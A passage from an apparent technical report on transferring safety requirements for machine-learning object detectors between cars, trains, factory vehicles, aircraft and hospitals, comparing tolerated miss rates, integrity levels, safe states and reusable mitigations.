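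| Encounters | 30 per hour | 1 per year | 10 per hour |
| Tolerated misses | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1% of encounters | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Permitted misses | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Test encounters without a miss, for 95% confidence | 900 million | 300 | 3 million |

The train's detector is allowed to miss a share of people three million times as large as the car's. Most of this difference arises because the car meets people about 260,000 times as often. The rest comes from the tolerated hourly rate, which is about 11 times as high for the train. A detector that just met the train's limit would miss someone about every three hours if it were installed in the city car.

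The time window also changes. Twelve images at ten per second take 1.2 seconds, in which the car travels 17 metres and the train 40. That adds more than 70% to the distance the car needs to stop but only 6% to the train's, so a train's system has time to examine many more images before it must respond. A much weaker model would then satisfy the binomial formula. But a person who is four pixels tall in one image is no easier to recognise in the next, so the formula would set the requirement too low.

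Zeller and Schnitzer point out that fog and heavy rain matter for a regional train but generally not for vehicles inside a factory. Workers crouch, carry boxes and wear protective suits more often than pedestrians do. The company would therefore have to rewrite its data requirements and repeat its tests for both products, even if it kept the same network design.

Another industry can keep the form of each criterion, with its slots for property, measure, limit and conditions, and the formulas for stopping distance, encounters and test size, but it would have to replace every number.

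A narrower operating domain can make the transfer easier. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, describes a project on driverless shunting without passengers at up to 40 km/h. With the same brakes and reaction time, a train at that speed needs about 74 metres to stop. That is within SMIRK's 80-metre range, so the detection range the train needs is closer to a car's than to that of a regional train at full speed. The signalling system also keeps other trains away, so the detector does not have to detect them.

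### Safe states, human fallback and integrity levels

A rule such as "when in doubt, stop" transfers from a car to a robot but not to an aircraft in flight or a hospital. A car that can no longer rely on its camera can slow down and stop, and a robot arm can stop within moments. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so if a component switches itself off, something else must take over. Pai's sign detector avoids this problem only because the aircraft is on the ground. In intensive care, giving no treatment can be as dangerous as giving the wrong one.

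Stopping also has different consequences in different industries. It interrupts production in a factory, may cause a rear-end collision in a car, and can throw standing passengers to the floor on a train. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for automated trains. Engineers therefore have to derive the limit on false alarms from a different consequence each time, even where the limit on how often the system may miss a person stays the same.

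Many limits also depend on a human catching some of the errors. Pai's limit on missing alerts would be 100 times lower if no pilots were watching and the failure counted as major. Röhrig rejects directly transferring acceptance criteria from driver assistance in cars, or from EASA's guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people, because the train's detector has to replace the driver completely.

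Integrity levels look like a common currency, but they do not convert reliably. The table sorts them by the highest failure rate they permit.

| Failures per hour, below | Machinery | Rail | Car hardware | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | | Major failure |
| 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | | |
| 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | B and C | Hazardous failure |
| 10⁻⁸ | | 4 | D | |
| 10⁻⁹ | | | | Catastrophic failure |

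(Machinery levels a and c have limits of 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁶.)

The names can mislead, because level B for cars is 100 times stricter than level b for machinery, and D is 100 times stricter than d. Even levels in the same row are not equivalent. The aircraft figures apply to each flight hour, whether or not the function is in use, and unlike the levels for cars and machinery, they don't account for how often people are exposed. A supplier who has developed a detector to level d for a factory cannot look up the corresponding level for a car, so the carmaker has to rate the hazard again for road use.

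For learned components, a level also does not specify which development methods are sufficient. Röhrig finds no universal package of measures that fits a given railway level, so developers have to show for each application that their measures are effective enough.

### Can developers reuse the remedies?

Abrecht and colleagues argue that projects can share safety concerns, but that the measures against them (mitigations) usually need adapting to each use. They were writing about perception in automated driving and did not extend the argument to other industries. Evidence from trains and factories mostly supports extending it, though both parts of the argument need qualifying.

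Most of the concerns that safe.trAIn used would also make sense for a car or a robot, but engineers still have to judge which ones matter, and they can get this wrong. Zeller and Schnitzer dropped the concern that the meaning of a category may change over time, reasoning that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is true of people, but the train also has to detect large obstacles such as cars and trucks, whose appearance changes within a few years. The railway team would have done better to keep the concern and ask which objects it applies to.

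Developers can reuse the idea of a mitigation from another industry, but they have to measure again how many errors it catches. All three industries combine different sensors or several views, and all three can compare successive images. A measure that works in one place may still fail in another for physical reasons. Kurzidem and colleagues add a conventional motion detector to detect people whom the learned model misses. This is practical because their cameras hang from the ceiling and the background stays still, whereas from a moving car the whole scene is in motion. Even in the factory, the motion detector is a poor remedy for one of the cases they list, a person lying on the floor, if that person is unconscious and not moving.

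#### Is a general method too vague to be useful?

The steps and patterns may transfer so well largely because they leave out the difficult parts. Paterson and colleagues themselves leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the properties that the data should have. Zeller and Schnitzer call AMLAS generic because it does not assume any particular strengths or weaknesses of AI. Sahu and Carlan's testing process works for both signs and tracks partly because somebody else has to supply the limit. TÜV NORD and Röhrig report that assessing systems that use machine learning depends more on individual expert judgement, and less on checking conformity with rules, than assessing conventional ones. A company that follows a general procedure therefore cannot be sure in advance that an assessor will accept the result.

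A method without numbers can still be useful. It made the sepsis team define unsafe treatment before setting requirements on the model, and it gave the prostate cancer team a place to record a hazard that appeared only in use.

The car, train and factory vehicle examples also support the earlier case for standardising the calculation but not the limits. All three use the same inputs: speed, braking rate, reaction time, encounters per hour and a tolerated failure rate. The answers differ by a factor of millions, but an assessor from any of the three industries could check them.
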